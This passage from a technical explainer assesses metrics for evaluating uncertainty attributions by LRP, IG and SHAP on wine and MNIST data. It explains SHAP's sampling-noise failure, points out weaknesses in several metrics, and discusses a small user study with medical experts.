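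Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the attribution with an approximation of what dropout should produce. It builds on the first-order method that Chiaburu and colleagues used to study the stability of explanations. For feature i, the approximation is

uᵢ ≈ p(1 − p) · Σⱼ (∂eᵢ/∂aⱼ)² · aⱼ²

where p is the dropout probability, aⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j, and eᵢ is the feature's ordinary attribution. Suppose p is 0.1, two hidden units have activations of 1 and 2, and eᵢ changes by 3 and 1 per unit of activation. The result is 0.09 × (9 + 4) = 1.17. This metric also has a cosine and a rank version, which brings the total to eight.

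No metric uses a known cause of the uncertainty in the original input. Relative rank improvement comes closest, because researchers know which feature they changed.

### Results on the wine data

The table gives the average results for dropout.

| Metric | Better | LRP | IG | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, cosine | higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Repeatability, rank | higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 |
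| Complexity | lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 2.378 |
| Relative input stability | lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 |
| Feature flipping | lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 |
| Relative rank improvement | higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.626 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.041 |

LRP and IG are close in every row, so the table gives little reason to prefer one. SHAP is last in every row except relative input stability, where it is far ahead. LRP and IG differ more on MNIST with dropout, where LRP has a cosine conveyance similarity of 0.949 and IG has 0.548. LRP's scores are also less spread out there, with a complexity of 3.321 against IG's 3.954.

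On the wine data, SHAP's explanations hardly change between runs when measured by cosine similarity, but the order of the features changes completely when measured by rank correlation. Both results are possible because SHAP gives the features nearly equal scores, so small changes can reorder them while barely affecting the cosine similarity. For example, if three features get scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 in one run and 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 in the next, the cosine similarity is 0.99 but the rank correlation is −0.5.

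SHAP's complexity of 2.378, just below the maximum of 2.398, confirms this. Eleven scores that varied randomly by about 20% around a common level would have a complexity of about 2.378, and the cosine between two runs would be about 0.96. The study's figures are almost the same, so SHAP's covariance scores here contain practically no information about which feature makes the network uncertain.

### Why SHAP fails here but not on a variance output

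In the tables of Iversen and colleagues, SHAP was the best method on the variance outputs, where it explained a single fixed function. Sampling error makes SHAP's scores for such a function too high in some runs and too low in others, so the errors cancel out over many runs. In a covariance explanation, the score is itself a variance, so random error in the attributions biases it upward.

In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that the variance of a sampled explanation is the variance from the models plus the average variance from the explanation method's own randomness. Suppose the networks' real disagreement about alcohol content has a variance of 0.01, and sampling adds 0.04. The score is then 0.05, and 80% of it is noise. Adding more networks doesn't reduce that share, because it only gives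 a more precise estimate of 0.05.

Using more samples for each explanation reduces the sampling variance, which equals the variance of a feature's contribution across random orders divided by the number of orders (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023, *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*). If 25 orders add 0.04, then 100 orders add 0.01, which is half of the score in the example, and 1,000 orders add 0.001, which is 9% of the score. Schiller and colleagues don't report how many they used. The default in Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* documentation is 25. In a different setting, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) found that sampled Shapley values became stable at around 1,000 samples.

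Chiaburu and colleagues observed the same kind of noise directly. As they perturbed inputs by smaller and smaller amounts, the variation in KernelSHAP and LIME explanations eventually stopped shrinking, because the methods' own sampling still added variation.

Random orders alone don't explain the wine results very well, though. If a feature interacts strongly with others, its contribution depends heavily on the order, so its sampling variance is large in every run. The resulting ranking would be wrong but repeatable. A rank correlation of 0.005 suggests instead that every feature received about the same amount of noise.

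Dropout could produce such noise. Shapley value sampling adds a feature and subtracts the old output from the new one. If the software switches off a new random set of units each time it runs the network, the two outputs come from different versions of the network, and their difference includes dropout noise whichever feature was added. This is an inference, but it can be checked against the code that Schiller and colleagues have published.

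A simple remedy would be to keep each version of the network fixed while SHAP explains it, and to use the same random orders for all versions. The sampled scores would then be a fixed linear function of each network's outputs and would add up to the prediction minus the output at the reference. IG, which did well, has both of these properties.

Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP to fail. The derivation of covariance explanations requires attributions that are linear in the prediction and add up to it, and they argue that stochastic sampling breaks these conditions. They included Shapley value sampling and LIME to see whether the metrics would score them poorly. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of the metrics, and it doesn't show that SHAP can't explain uncertainty.

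Other results support this interpretation. Bley and colleagues applied Shapley value sampling directly to the variance of ten networks on wine data, and it did about as well as IG on feature flipping. GradientSHAP also samples at random, but its cosine repeatability on MNIST was 0.975, close to IG's 0.986.

Even without any noise, the two uses of SHAP would not be equivalent. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) prove in *Explaining the Uncertain* that the variance of Shapley values generally differs from the Shapley values of the variance. In the earlier example with two linear models, for instance, the variances of the features' scores were (4, 1), while the Shapley values of the ensemble variance were (2, −1).

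### What a good score can hide

The researchers change each of the 11 wine features in turn, so the old ranks run from 1 to 11. If the changed feature always moved to first place, the average relative rank improvement would be only 0.73, because a feature that was already first can't improve. If the new ranks were random, the average would be about −0.65. LRP (0.715) and IG (0.719) are close to the maximum, SHAP (−0.498) is slightly better than chance, and LIME (−2.012) is much worse than chance.

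The near-perfect results don't show which method is more accurate on ordinary wines, because any method that multiplies by the feature's value will pass the test. In a linear network with standardised inputs, a feature's attribution is its weight times its value, so the variance of the attribution grows with the square of the value. Moving a feature from one standard deviation to four makes its uncertainty score 16 times as large. The higher score is correct, because the networks do disagree more about such an extreme input.

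SHAP's lead in relative input stability probably comes from its flat scores. The metric divides each score's change by the score itself, so a rise of 0.01 is a relative change of 10 for a score of 0.001 but only 0.25 for a score of 0.04. LRP and IG give some features scores near zero, while SHAP's noise keeps all of its scores well above zero. Schiller and colleagues also found that a few extreme inputs dominate the averages, and they advise against using the mean for this metric.

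Conveyance similarity has a different weakness, since it compares each method with an approximation of the same method. If IG consistently gave the wrong feature a high variance, the approximation could do so too, and the two would agree. The metric also favours dropconnect. With dropconnect, IG's cosine score on wine rises from 0.916 to 0.994. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, so IG's attributions are linear in the weights that dropconnect switches off, and a linear approximation of a linear function is exact. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that dropconnect gives better explanations.

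### Replacing features can add uncertainty

Feature flipping is the most common metric for whether an uncertainty attribution describes the model correctly. With dropout on the wine data, however, the variance seems to have risen on average instead of falling. Schiller and colleagues explain this by very small original variances and unfamiliar inputs.

Another, simpler reason would apply even if every altered wine were realistic. Once the test has replaced all the features with plausible values, the result is another wine with a typical variance. Suppose the average variance is 1 and two test wines start with variances of 0.5 and 1.5. If both end at 1, their final variances are 2 and 0.67 times their starting values, an average of 1.33. Even a perfect attribution can't prevent this increase, because the end point doesn't depend on the order in which the features were replaced.

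A bad ranking also hardly worsens a method's score on this test. SHAP's ranking of the wine features was close to random, but its score was only 9% worse than LRP's (1.219 against 1.115). A user who saw only the scores might think SHAP was a slightly weaker method. On MNIST with dropout, all four methods scored between 0.745 and 0.749.

Researchers disagree about what should happen when they remove uncertain features. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), who are not the UA-Backprop team, remove the features with the highest uncertainty scores, retrain the model, and count it as a good sign if the model still predicts well. But in the earlier example of the unusually large house, size both drives the predicted price and makes it uncertain. A correct uncertainty attribution would give size a high score, and would fail this test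 because removing size would make the model predict much worse.

### Do the metrics agree with each other?

Schiller and colleagues ran several checks on the metrics themselves. One of them, inter-method reliability, measures whether two attribution methods score well and badly on the same test inputs under a given metric. It is easily mistaken for a measure of whether the methods identify the same features. Suppose LRP has feature-flipping scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 on three wines, and IG has 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The reliability is a perfect 1, even if LRP attributes the uncertainty for every wine to alcohol and IG attributes it to acidity.

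So the abstract's statement that "inter-method agreement remains low" is not evidence that LRP and IG highlight different features. The study doesn't report how often they do. Krishna and colleagues measured the overlap between the features that different methods highlight when explaining predictions, and the same calculation would work for uncertainty scores.

High inter-method reliability isn't necessarily a good sign. Feature flipping has the highest on the wine data, at 0.821. If a wine's original variance largely determines its flipping score, every method will do badly on the same wines, whichever features the method highlights. On MNIST, feature flipping's reliability is only 0.036.

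Ranking consistency is more useful for choosing a method. It measures whether the methods rank in the same order across inputs. On the wine data, it is 0.862 for the rank version of conveyance similarity and 0.845 for feature flipping, but only 0.136 for relative input stability. Some of the high values probably reflect easy comparisons, since SHAP and LIME did much worse than the rest. These values don't show that the metrics can reliably order LRP, IG and gradient × input.

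The two kinds of conveyance metric are barely correlated. For each method, Schiller and colleagues compared relative rank improvement with conveyance similarity over the wine inputs, and all the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.09. They conclude that the metrics measure different aspects of conveyance. That may be true, but LRP and IG were also so close to the maximum rank improvement that there was little variation to correlate. SHAP's correlation was probably low because both metrics mostly measured noise.

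On MNIST, relative rank improvement was negative for every method, from −0.144 for GradientSHAP to −0.440 for LRP. The test inverts the colours in 25 random patches of an image, and Schiller and colleagues suspect that this kind of change may not suit the metric. The formula also lowers the average, because it weighs falls in rank more heavily than rises. A patch that rises from 300th to 100th place gets 0.67, while one that falls from 100th to 300th gets −2, so equal numbers of each would average −0.67. Turning white ink black can easily cause such a fall, because methods that multiply by brightness give a black pixel a score of zero.

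Black pixels may also explain why rank repeatability on MNIST was 1.000 for every method, including GradientSHAP. About four-fifths of a typical digit image is black. If those pixels always score zero and the rest score above zero, the rank correlation between two runs is about 0.98 even when the order of the remaining pixels is random. The metric then mostly measures whether the method separates ink from background.

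### Evidence from users

People can also judge an explanation, and in medicine they may know things about a case that no metric includes. Wang and colleagues tested this with five medical experts in a study presented at a data-mining conference in November 2026. The study used an explanation method called egRUE instead of LRP, IG or SHAP. egRUE rebuilds the input from the network's internal features. An input feature gets a high uncertainty score if its rebuilt value is far off and Expected Gradients rates it as important to the prediction. For example, an error of 0.6 on a feature with half the total importance gives a score of 0.3.

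In one case from a lung cancer dataset, the model wrongly predicted cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 was attributed to smoking. An oncologist commented that one would need to know how much the patient smoked, not just whether he did. Uncertainty attributions are meant to help in this way, by showing the doctor what to ask next.

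In the main task, the experts judged nine classifications of blood cells. Three were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. For each one, the experts saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the model. They then saw the explanation and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed.

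Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions, so the uncertainty score alone did not protect them from errors. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Results were mixed when the model was wrong but had low uncertainty. In four of those 15 responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction, and each time gave as the reason that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty.

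Wang and colleagues present those four cases as a sign that the explanations made sense to the experts. But the cases also warn that a plausible explanation can make someone trust an error. The study is small, and every expert saw the same kind of explanation. Without a group that saw shuffled or deliberately wrong explanations, we can't know whether the experts responded to the right pixels or just to a convincing picture. The experts also reported changes in confidence but didn't make a new diagnosis, so the study can't show whether their decisions improved.

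Research on explanations of predictions gives reason to take that possibility seriously. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples often made users rely more on a model even when it was wrong. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people saw explanations of a biased model with one of three amounts of detailed-looking but distracting information. As the title indicates, such information can lead people to support a model that doesn't deserve it. SHAP's covariance scores for the wine data would be a good way to test whether explanations of uncertainty have the same effect. Each of the 11 features has a score, and the scores hardly change in size from run to run, but their order is random.
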